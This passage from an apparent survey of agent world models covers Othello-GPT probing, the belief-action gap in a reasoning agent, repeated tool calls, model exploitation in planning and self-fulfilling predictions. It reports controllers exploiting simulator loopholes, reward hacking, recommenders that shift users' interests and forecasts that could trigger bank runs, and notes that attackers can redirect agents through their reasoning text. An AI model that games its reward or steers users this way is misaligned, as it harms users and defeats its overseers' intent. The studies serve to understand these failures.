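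A two-layer probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They picked a square, such as one holding a white disk, and adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe read the disk as black. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because those layers partly restored the original board from unedited activity.

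The edited network should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Compared with the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler edit. Linear probes had done badly at telling black disks from white ones, with an accuracy of about 75%. But they reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. To change a disk's owner, Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's direction v to the activity x at each layer:

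x′ = x + αv

Editing the network's internal representation of the board reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it may have a second method that does not need every square. Editing the board representation still changed the moves in late positions.

These edits show that the network uses its board to find legal moves, but not that its picture of the game is coherent in every respect. Vafa and colleagues' tests on Othello gave reason to doubt that it is.

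Model size has a limited effect on whether stored information influences a network's actions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. The one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the board state from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks. Editing this internal board state did not change the one-layer network's moves, but a four-layer network responded to edits much like the eight-layer one. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although probes were almost perfectly accurate there.

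Edits at the last two layers probably come too late, after the network has computed its moves. The same may be true of the one-layer network, since an edit after its only layer leaves almost no computation that could use the new board. Extra layers therefore let the network use the information it had stored. This finding is narrower than the claim that larger language models are better at acting on the information they store.

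### Measuring the gap between belief and action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for unused information in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. The model had to collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. At each step it received the whole grid and was told whether it held the key, then wrote out its reasoning and moved one cell. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions. For comparison, the researchers also forced the model to move before doing any reasoning.

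Probes supplied an estimate of the model's belief, meaning a probability for each combination of position, key and door. Okcu and colleagues also gave each state a value, fitted so that the model's own moves tended to lead to states with high values. The belief-action gap is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best single move under its decoded belief:

R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

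Here a is the chosen move, V(s, a) is the value of the state that a leads to from state s, E is the average over the decoded belief, and the maximum is over all possible moves a′.

Suppose the probes assign an 80% probability to the agent being just below the key and 20% to it being just to the left of the key.

| Move | Value if below the key (80%) | Value if left of the key (20%) | Expected value |
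|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Right | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |

If the agent moves right, the gap between the best move and its own is 8.4 − 5.2 = 3.2. An agent that knew its position could always get 10, which is 1.6 more than the best move under uncertainty. Okcu and colleagues record this loss of 1.6 separately, so that uncertainty about the state does not count as a failure to use information. The total expected loss is 3.2 + 1.6 = 4.8.

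The table gives their averages over all decisions, except in the last two rows, which cover only states that were not in the probes' training data.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Exact position decoded correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

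Reasoning cut the gap by 43%, even though the decoded belief became less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can align actions with beliefs without making the estimate of the state more precise.

However, the gap can also shrink when the belief becomes less certain, even if the agent makes the same move. If the probabilities in the example changed from 80–20 to 50–50, moving right would be worth 7 and moving up 6. The gap for moving right would drop from 3.2 to zero, but the loss from uncertainty would rise from 1.6 to 3. On states that were new to the probes, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but the total loss fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

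The fitted values also predicted the model's moves poorly. They were right for only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted them separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. The model may still have tracked its position despite the less precise decoding, because the probes read only the last three tokens of the reasoning and the network could still use the grid in its prompt.

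### Walking into a known wall

Direct questions give clearer evidence. Okcu and colleagues examined 13 decisions, most of them chosen because the model had made a bad move. In three, the model tried to walk into a wall, but when asked, it correctly answered each time that the direction was blocked. Three selected cases cannot show how common this is. The model also answered the questions in separate runs, so the questions may have led it to check something it had not checked when it moved.

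In a larger experiment, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move each time. Across 1,276 decisions, the preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. For 46 of these decisions, the researchers also asked at each point about the four neighboring walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer becoming right or wrong.

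In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. So the model was often right about its immediate surroundings when it switched to a worse move, but it could still have been wrong about the route, which the six questions did not cover.

### Changing the reasoning, changing the activity

To find out what controls the move, Okcu and colleagues first edited the text of the reasoning by adding a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model had given its original choice a probability below 70%, it always switched to the suggested move. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. When they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched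 the reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move that matched the prompt.

Edits to internal activity did much less. They targeted the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how settled the model's choice was. Pushing the activity toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity at those tokens in one layer with activity from another decision worked 20.8% of the time.

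Text can affect the move only by changing the network's activity, so some edit to the activity must be able to do what the added sentence did. The tested edits may have failed because the probe had found how decided the model was rather than which move it preferred. They also left the rest of the reasoning in place, where the network could still use it. Li and colleagues had met a similar problem in Othello-GPT and edited several layers in turn. In practice, an agent's own reasoning text gives both developers and attackers a powerful way to redirect it.

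### Repeating a call that just failed

When an agent's call to a tool fails, most agent software adds the call and the error message to the record the model reads next. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested how this affects six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model assigned probabilities to four candidate calls: the one that had failed, the correct one and two other wrong ones. On average, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the record included the failure.

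SmolLM2 was the only family tested at three sizes. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model's most likely output after the failure exactly copied the failed call. Before the failure, that share was zero at every size.

| Parameters | Probability of the failed call, before | After | Exact copy after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| 360 million | 12% | 75% | 41% |
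| 1.7 billion | 5% | 48% | 27% |

The models might have misunderstood the error message, or they might have been copying text from the record. Gumaan separated these explanations by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that the software had recorded the call. The failed call still became much more likely, and its presence in the record accounted for 83% of the total effect. In SmolLM2, this copying effect fell by almost half between the smallest and largest models, but the effect of the error message hardly changed. The message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool again. In a second test, on repairing programs, real Python error messages sometimes made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but the copying effect was much larger.

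The model family mattered as well. A Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters gave the failed call a probability of only 30%, well below the largest SmolLM2's. A line fitted to all six models implies that the effect would vanish at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan therefore declines to predict what happens in larger models.

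Gumaan also let a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model work through 24 tasks by itself. With the usual record, 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting failed calls from the record raised this to 80%, because the model received the same text as before and, with no randomness in its choices, produced the same call. Blocking exact repeats cut the rate to 8% but did not help the model complete more tasks. In one task, the model had made the same invalid call five times in a row. When the software blocked the repeats, the model kept the call and added pieces of the error message to it.

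### Knowing the best action and choosing another

Copying seems to weaken further in larger models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 models choose among ten buttons with different average rewards, after a history in which one button appeared many times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on similar tasks also reduced the small model's rate from 70% to 35% when the history contained few repeats, but the rate stayed high when there were many.

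The large model had a different problem. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use a standard method that adds a bonus to buttons the player has rarely tried, since they might be better. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even when its calculation was correct, it pressed the button the method recommended only 21% of the time, and the best button it had already tried 58% of the time.

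This habit leaves an agent short of information later. Without help, the larger models tried only about 65% of the ten buttons in 50 turns. When Schmied and colleagues made the 27-billion-parameter model try every button first, it did almost as well as the standard method. The model could choose well once it had enough information, but it did not follow its own calculation of how to get that information.

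### Which failures more information would fix

An agent can make an unwanted purchase because it lacks information or because it fails to use information it has. A more accurate world model could prevent the earlier "Buy now" mistake. But if the agent clicks the button even though it can correctly answer that this places the order at once, the remedy has to change how it chooses actions. The taxi models that failed after detours did so because their maps were wrong. The moves into walls, the ignored calculations and most of the repeated calls look like failures to use available information.

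Telling the agent the missing fact does not always show whether it lacked the fact or had it and didn't use it. The sentences Okcu and colleagues added show that text in a model's input can change its choice very easily, so a reminder might work even if the model had the fact all along. Asking the agent about the fact first, in a separate run, helps, although the question can itself lead the agent to work out the answer.

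Little is known about how the second problem changes with model size. Okcu and colleagues tested a single language model, and Schmied and colleagues compared calculations with choices only at 27 billion parameters. Larger models often have better world models, which should reduce the first problem, but the second could then account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes. Suppose a small agent makes 40 mistakes, 30 from missing information and 10 from ignoring information it has. If a larger agent makes only 5 mistakes from missing information but still makes 10 from ignoring what it has, the share from ignored information rises from a quarter to two-thirds, even though the larger agent is no worse at using what it knows.

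Running the grid experiment on models of several sizes, all built the same way, would help. Researchers could measure the loss in extra steps to the goal, which they can calculate exactly in such a small grid, instead of relying on values fitted separately to each model's behavior.

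## Planning with an inaccurate world model

An agent that acts on everything its world model predicts can still choose badly if some of the predictions are wrong. Planning can make this worse through model exploitation, in which the agent chooses a plan because the model overrates it. Larger world models usually predict better on average, but their errors can still make a bad plan look better than a good one.

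### One overrated route

Planning with a world model is a loop. The agent proposes several plans, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and the agent starts on the plan with the best predicted outcome. The agent then plans again from the state that actually results in the real environment.

Suppose a delivery agent can take a safe route, which is always worth 6 points, or a risky one over a bridge. The risky route is worth 10 points if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed. The bridge is open 40% of the time, but the world model predicts 70%.

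| Route | True average value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 6 |
| Risky | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

The agent takes the risky route, expecting 7 points. It gets 4 on average, 2 fewer than the safe route would have paid.

If the model had overrated both routes by 3 points, the predictions would have been 9 and 7, and the agent would have chosen correctly. An error only does harm here if it changes which plan ranks highest. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-driving cars, proves that the loss from a wrong choice is at most the model's overestimate of the chosen plan minus its overestimate of the best one. For the two routes, the limit is 3 − 0 = 3 points, and the actual loss is 2.

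### Why searching more plans selects larger overestimates

A world model can be right on average about every plan and still be too optimistic about the plan the agent chooses, because the agent favors plans whose predictions happen to be too high. This is known as the optimizer's curse. If n plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best-looking plan is overrated by roughly

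σ√(2 ln n)

Suppose an agent compares equally expensive offers and its cost estimates are typically off by 2 dollars. The formula somewhat overestimates the average when n is small, so the table also gives the exact value.

| Offers compared | Formula | Exact average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.29 | $3.08 |
| 100 | $6.07 | $5.02 |
| 1,000 | $7.43 | $6.48 |
| 10,000 | $8.58 | $7.70 |

Because these offers are equally good, the agent gets less than it predicted but loses nothing by its choice. More search leads to worse choices when the model is less accurate about the worse plans. Suppose familiar plans are worth 6 points, with a typical prediction error of 0.5, and unfamiliar plans are worth 4, with a typical error of 2. An agent that compares one plan of each kind picks the familiar one about 83% of the time. With 100 of each, the best familiar plan looks worth about 7.3 points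 and the best unfamiliar one about 9.0, so the agent almost always picks an unfamiliar plan and gets 4.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, looked for this effect in world models that predict the results of a simulated robot's actions. At each decision, they saved up to 128 of the planner's candidate plans and ran every one in the simulator to find its true outcome. Adding candidates kept improving the result when they chose using the true outcomes, but the improvement leveled off when they chose using the world model's predictions.

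This optimism also appears in plans that an agent carries out. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared each executed plan's predicted return with the return the agent received in tests of safe navigation. Every planner overestimated the return by about 2 points when it looked 10 steps ahead and by about 2.5 when it looked 30 ahead. Part of this came from the value estimates, which were optimistic by design. A planner that used gradients to improve its plans was no more optimistic than one that sampled plans at random, so a more sophisticated search does not necessarily exploit the model's errors more.

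### Fireballs that existed only in the model

In an early demonstration, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a scene from the video game Doom. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber first trained a world model with about 6 million parameters on 10,000 games of random play. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside that model.

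In early experiments, the controller learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't have this effect in the real game. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which made such loopholes easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulation more random. Their world model predicted a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controlled how widely it sampled from that range.

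| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent acting at random in the real game scored 210, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in simulation had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored perfectly without finding a loophole. At 1.15, the simulation was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in reality than in training. At higher temperatures, the added randomness made the simulation too hard to learn from.

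### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The two routes fit a general definition from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Taking the safe route has a higher value than taking the risky route in reality (6 versus 4), but the risky route has the higher value in the model (7 versus 6).

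The paper's main theorem is that reversals of this kind are essentially unavoidable when an agent has many policies to choose from. For example, suppose an agent leaves early with probability a and takes the motorway with probability b. Its real score is 2a + b, but its world model predicts a + 2b. Raising either probability increases both scores. But if the agent raises a by 0.10 and lowers b by 0.15, its real score rises by 0.05 while its predicted score falls by 0.20, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

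The proof extends this to any environment with a finite number of states and actions. Around any policy, either some small adjustment raises the real value and lowers the predicted one, or both values rise fastest in the same direction. If the directions match everywhere, the model ranks all policies correctly. So the only models without a reversal are those that rank every policy correctly and those that predict the same value for all of them. The theorem requires the set of policies to include at least one policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not avoid this result, because that set also meets the condition.

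The theorem does not establish how much an agent will lose. A reversal can be tiny or involve two mediocre policies that the planner would never choose.

The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues proposed for reward hacking in 2022. They compared two reward functions in one environment, such as the one a designer intended and the one the agent was trained on, and called the pair hackable if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. They proved that hackability is also unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the two functions give the same ranking or one gives every policy the same value. The proof for world models covers their result as a special case.

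World models are in one respect harder to make safe than reward functions. Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite list of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, some imperfect reward function always exists that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same guarantee for world models.

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking by constructing a reward function that prefers the same wrong policy, but not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation. Suppose an agent earns a point whenever it presses the left button, whatever else is happening. Rewarding the right button by mistake would teach it the wrong policy, but a wrong prediction about what happens next wouldn't affect whether it should always press left or always press right. This follows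 from how the two terms are defined and isn't evidence of how often deployed models hack their rewards, which has to be measured.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

A weaker guarantee is possible if we ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model ε-exploitable if it reverses the ranking of two policies and both the real and the predicted gaps between their values exceed ε. Whether this can happen depends on the model's error and on how far ahead the agent plans.

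The error, δ, is the largest difference between predicted and true probabilities for the next state, over all states and actions. For the bridge, it is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the horizon is at most

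H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

The table gives the safe horizon for an agent that can tolerate reversals of up to one point.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon H |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

Planning about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate if the acceptable loss stays fixed. If the acceptable loss grows with the horizon, since losing one point matters less when there are 100 to win, the model needs to be only about ten times more accurate.

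The limit is exact in the worst case. At any longer horizon, at least one model with the same error is unsafe, though many models will do better. The requirement that δ cover every state and action is harder to meet. A single badly modeled situation is enough to shorten the guaranteed horizon, even if the model is accurate everywhere else.

### Previewing a terminal agent's commands

Some agents run commands in a computer's terminal, and these can be impossible to undo. One proposed safeguard is to have a language model predict what a command will do before the agent runs it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested two models trained to make such predictions, Qwen-AgentWorld with 35 billion parameters and Meta's Code World Model with 32 billion. It compared their predictions for 700 short scripts, designed to be hard to predict, with what happened when the scripts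 ran in an isolated environment.

Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exact output of 48% of the scripts, and Code World Model predicted 23%. They did better on the exit code, a number that shows whether a script succeeded, with 91% and 77% correct. But most of the scripts succeeded, so a model could score well by usually predicting success. The table separates the scripts by their actual result.

| What happened | Scripts | Exit code correct, Qwen-AgentWorld | Exit code correct, Code World Model |
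|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Ended with an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Of the 88 scripts that failed, Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the outcome of 41 and Code World Model correctly predicted 2, so the models were least reliable where a preview is most needed. They also underestimated running times in 95% of cases, sometimes predicting less than a second for a script that ran for tens of minutes.

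These error rates are for deliberately difficult scripts, and everyday commands should be easier. But an agent that previews several commands and picks the one with the best preview will tend to pick commands whose previews are too optimistic. An attacker who needs only one script to get through will also tend to select scripts with this kind of error.

Some of the errors come from missing information. Imgrund and colleagues describe a cleanup script that looks up the name of a folder in the computer's settings. The world model predicts what would happen if the setting existed, as it does on many machines, but on this one it is missing and the script deletes system files instead. A bigger network could not infer from the script alone how a particular machine is configured. It also could not predict the running time of every program, because that would solve the halting problem, which Alan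 Turing proved impossible for any program. Misleading code and planted instructions were much less of a problem for Qwen-AgentWorld, which predicted the exact output for more than 90% of those scripts. Imgrund and colleagues consider such weaknesses fixable with better models.

### Remedies and what they give up

**Averaging several models** reduces errors that the models do not share. Lu and colleagues trained three copies of a world model from different random seeds and ranked plans by the average of their standardized scores, with a penalty for disagreement. On a task of pushing a block to a target, this raised the success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%. Scoring three times as many plans with a single model did not help (89.3%). Across nine comparisons on three tasks, however, the average improvement from averaging models was only half a percentage point.

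Averaging the copies helps only a little because they make similar mistakes. If their errors were independent, averaging three would cut the typical error by 42%. On the block-pushing task, the correlation between the errors was about 0.8, so the reduction is only 7%. Errors were less correlated between copies trained with different recipes. The method also needs three times the computation, and in one setup a single planning call took 74 seconds instead of 24.

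Another option is to keep the simulated plans short, so that errors have fewer steps to build up. But a short plan may end before the benefit of a good first move shows. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the learned world model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors. The planner simulated five steps at a time and chose the actions that brought a robot arm closest to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The arm may first have to move away from the target, for example to get into position for a grasp, and the planner would rate a five-step plan that does this as a bad one.

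With the learned model, extending plans from five to twenty steps raised the success rate on eight tasks from 16.9% to 36.9%, even though errors had longer to accumulate. So a developer who shortens plans to limit these errors can reduce success more than the errors would have. Nearby intermediate targets avoid this problem, but in these experiments the targets came from an expert's demonstration.

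**Penalties for uncertainty** steer the agent away from plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three world models predict that the bridge is open with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which makes the risky route worth 5, 7 or 9 points. If the agent subtracts the standard deviation, 2, from the average, the route scores 5 and the agent takes the safe one. But if all three models predict 0.7, there is no penalty and the agent still mistakenly takes the risky route. The penalty can also rule out good plans. A new route that is actually worth 8 points would also score 5 if the models predicted values of 5, 8 and 11.

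Several established methods take this approach. MOPO subtracts a penalty for disagreement between models, MOReL stops a simulated plan when uncertainty passes a threshold, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. All three make it harder for an agent to improve on the behavior in its training data.

Developers can instead correct the model where it is wrong. For self-driving cars, the missing data are mostly examples of failures, which are dangerous to collect on public roads. Qu and colleagues let poorly trained drivers crash in simulation and had an expert driving program label the right action at every step. This method requires a realistic simulator and a competent expert.

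Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose a repair that needs neither demonstrations nor further interaction with the environment. A person compares two simulated events and picks the more realistic one. Training then adjusts the world model so that it gives the preferred event a higher probability. If ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an event, the predicted chance that the person prefers event A to event B is

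P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

People comparing simulations have to be asked which one is more realistic. In a maze, one simulated agent might reach the goal in seven steps and another in three by walking through a wall. If people were asked which agent did better, they could choose the second and reinforce the world model's error.

RENEW collects comparisons in situations where several versions of the model disagree, since those are the most likely to contain exploitable errors. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number in randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%.

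Each comparison carries little information, though. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also used a program with access to the true rules instead of human judges, and tested only small, simple environments. They measured prediction error and uncertainty, so they haven't shown that an agent planning with the repaired model would make better choices. The method is also aimed at obvious violations of physics, so it would help much less with the bridge, which could realistically be open or closed on any trip.

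### What a larger world model changes

When errors are independent and similar in size, better accuracy easily offsets the optimism added by more search. Halving the typical error from $2 to $1 lets an agent compare about 600 offers with no more optimism than it had with 10. A larger world model should then help a lot.

Real errors are often concentrated in unfamiliar situations, and an average can hide them. Suppose an agent can choose between the risky route over the bridge and 99 familiar routes, each of which earns 10 points with probability 0.6. A small world model overestimates the probability of success by 0.05 on the familiar routes and by 0.3 on the bridge. A larger model, trained on no more data about the bridge, reduces the familiar errors to 0.01 but leaves the bridge error at 0.3. Its average error is about 75% lower, but under both models the expected score is 7 points for the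 bridge and at most 6.5 for any other route, so the agent takes the bridge with either one.

Lu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained existing models for longer. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7. In two combinations, prediction error fell by 23%, but on new test cases one closed 57% of the gap between the original model's choices and the choices made using true outcomes, while the other closed only 8%, which could have been chance. Much of the error that training removed had affected all the candidate plans equally, so removing it did not change their ranking. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) likewise reports that one correction to a world model could improve the ranking of actions more than another, even though it left more prediction error.

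Those studies varied training or applied corrections, whereas Alrasheed and colleagues varied model size, from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters. The larger networks predicted better, but with five-step plans, networks of every size reliably recognized good actions only for targets up to ten steps away. Planning with the perfect simulator also failed for distant targets, so better prediction was unlikely to solve the problem. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which prediction errors are the main obstacle.

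Other results favor larger models. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports that planning success on simulated robot tasks rose predictably with training compute, that prediction loss strongly predicted that success, and that larger models tended to do better on a real robot. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025) used world models to pretrain a robot's controller, which then succeeded 86.7% of the time with a 1-million-parameter world model and 91.0% with a 50-million-parameter one. Doubling the larger model's size improved the predicted images but not the success rate. Whether size helps planning can depend on the rest of the system, as Garrido and colleagues found with their two kinds of action code.

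Part of the disagreement may come from how much the models in each study differ. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.01) between prediction error and planning success, but the 15 models it compared had errors within a range of only 15%. Over a wider range of errors, better prediction probably leads to better plans, since a model that predicts nothing correctly is useless for planning. Among models that are already fairly good, average error is a poor guide to which one will choose better actions.

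A developer can test the choices directly, as Lu and colleagues did, by running a sample of the candidate plans in a simulator and checking whether the world model ranks them in the right order. The sample should come from the planner that will use the model, because a planner finds errors that randomly chosen plans would rarely reveal.

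## Whether a system trained only to predict can act

In the first stage of its training, a language model only learns to predict text, with no planner to choose actions on purpose and no reward for outcomes. It can still affect the world, because publishing a prediction can change what happens next. Also, a prediction of what an agent would do becomes an action once software carries it out.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

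Abram Demski's short story about the "Predict-O-Matic" (2019) imagines a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. When it forecasts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects similar cases. A 2014 forecast put Ebola cases at 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened. It proved far too high, but was later credited with helping to trigger the international response. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction market odds can likewise coordinate voters, donors and journalists, and questions whether accuracy is the right test for such a market.

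Sometimes more than one forecast would prove accurate if published. Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance that a shaky bank will fail this week. If the figure is below 30%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails 10% of the time. If the figure is 30% or above, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 99% of the time. The last column gives the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0.

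| Published chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Does the forecast hold? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 40% | 99% | No | 0.36 |
| 99% | 99% | Yes | 0.01 |

Both 10% and 99% are accurate forecasts, so telling the system to be accurate does not settle which one it should publish. 99% also gets a better error score, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than a doubtful one. A system that published 99% would cause a bank run without having any goal about banks. Whether a trained system would tend to publish 99% depends on whether its training ever rewarded it for making the world easier to predict.

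### Does training reward influence?

A text predictor could start choosing answers for their effects even without such credit, according to an argument from 2019. Suppose a system has to name a promising material for solar cells, and its operators then feed it papers on whatever it names. Suppose also that papers on pyrite are confusing and papers on hematite are clear. To predict one word well, the system has to consider the text that will follow, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. If it favors coherent continuations, it may give "pyrite" a lower probability because confusing papers would come next, and answer "hematite" instead.

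This would be a mistake in reasoning. If naming pyrite leads to confusing papers, the system should predict confusing papers after that answer without changing its assessment of pyrite. The argument is only that a system relying on rules of thumb will sometimes get this wrong, as people do.

The main reply is that developers usually collect pretraining text in advance, so the model's guesses do not affect which text it sees next. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters, makes the correct next word more likely. If the model predicts an EU law on potatoes and the text has one on corn, the update makes "corn" more likely. An odd guess counts as an error even if it would have made later text easier to predict.

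Lukas Finnveden largely accepts this reply in a discussion of *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), but only for a model that trains on data it cannot affect and then stays fixed. If a model's predictions do affect the data used to judge it, Finnveden expects enough training to favor models that find self-fulfilling answers. Demski adds that self-fulfilling answers can arise even if nothing in the system searches for them. If someone often asks the system what they will do next and tends to follow the answer, their behavior becomes slightly more regular. The system then learns this pattern, and its next answers reinforce it.

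### Experiments on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which training methods lead a system to exploit its influence. In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the first number now, but removes the error on the second at the next step.

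Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to make the false prediction. Each learner still adjusted its parameters only to reduce its current error, but those that happened to make their own later predictions easier scored better, so the method copied them.

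In a second test, a learner gained half a point by defecting but lost a full point on the next step. Krueger and colleagues set it to value only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward from each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any copying between learners. A learner that has been cooperating usually receives the benefit of its previous move as it cooperates again, so it overestimates the immediate reward from cooperating. A learner set to ignore future rewards may therefore still act as if it valued them.

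One remedy was to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of each investment. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests but failed in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where showing people an article raised their interest in its topic and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. The recommender could become more accurate by learning what people click or by changing who its users were and what they liked. Population-based training raised accuracy faster but also made users' interests shift faster and further.

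The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues used a one-layer network throughout, so the result concerns skill rather than the number of parameters. Still, it suggests that a larger model could exploit such an incentive more fully if its training contained one.

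Training a model to predict a fixed collection of text is most like the ordinary gradient descent in these tests. Later stages can be quite different, because a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval, or keeps whichever version performed best after release, selects models partly for their effects on people.

### When software carries out the prediction

A model can also act without any such feedback. The network described earlier, trained on recorded shopping sessions, only predicts the next page or click. If a program carries out the predicted clicks, the network works as a shopping agent with the same parameters as before. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues regard a model of human text as having no goals in itself, but they accept that the software around it or further training can easily give it goals.

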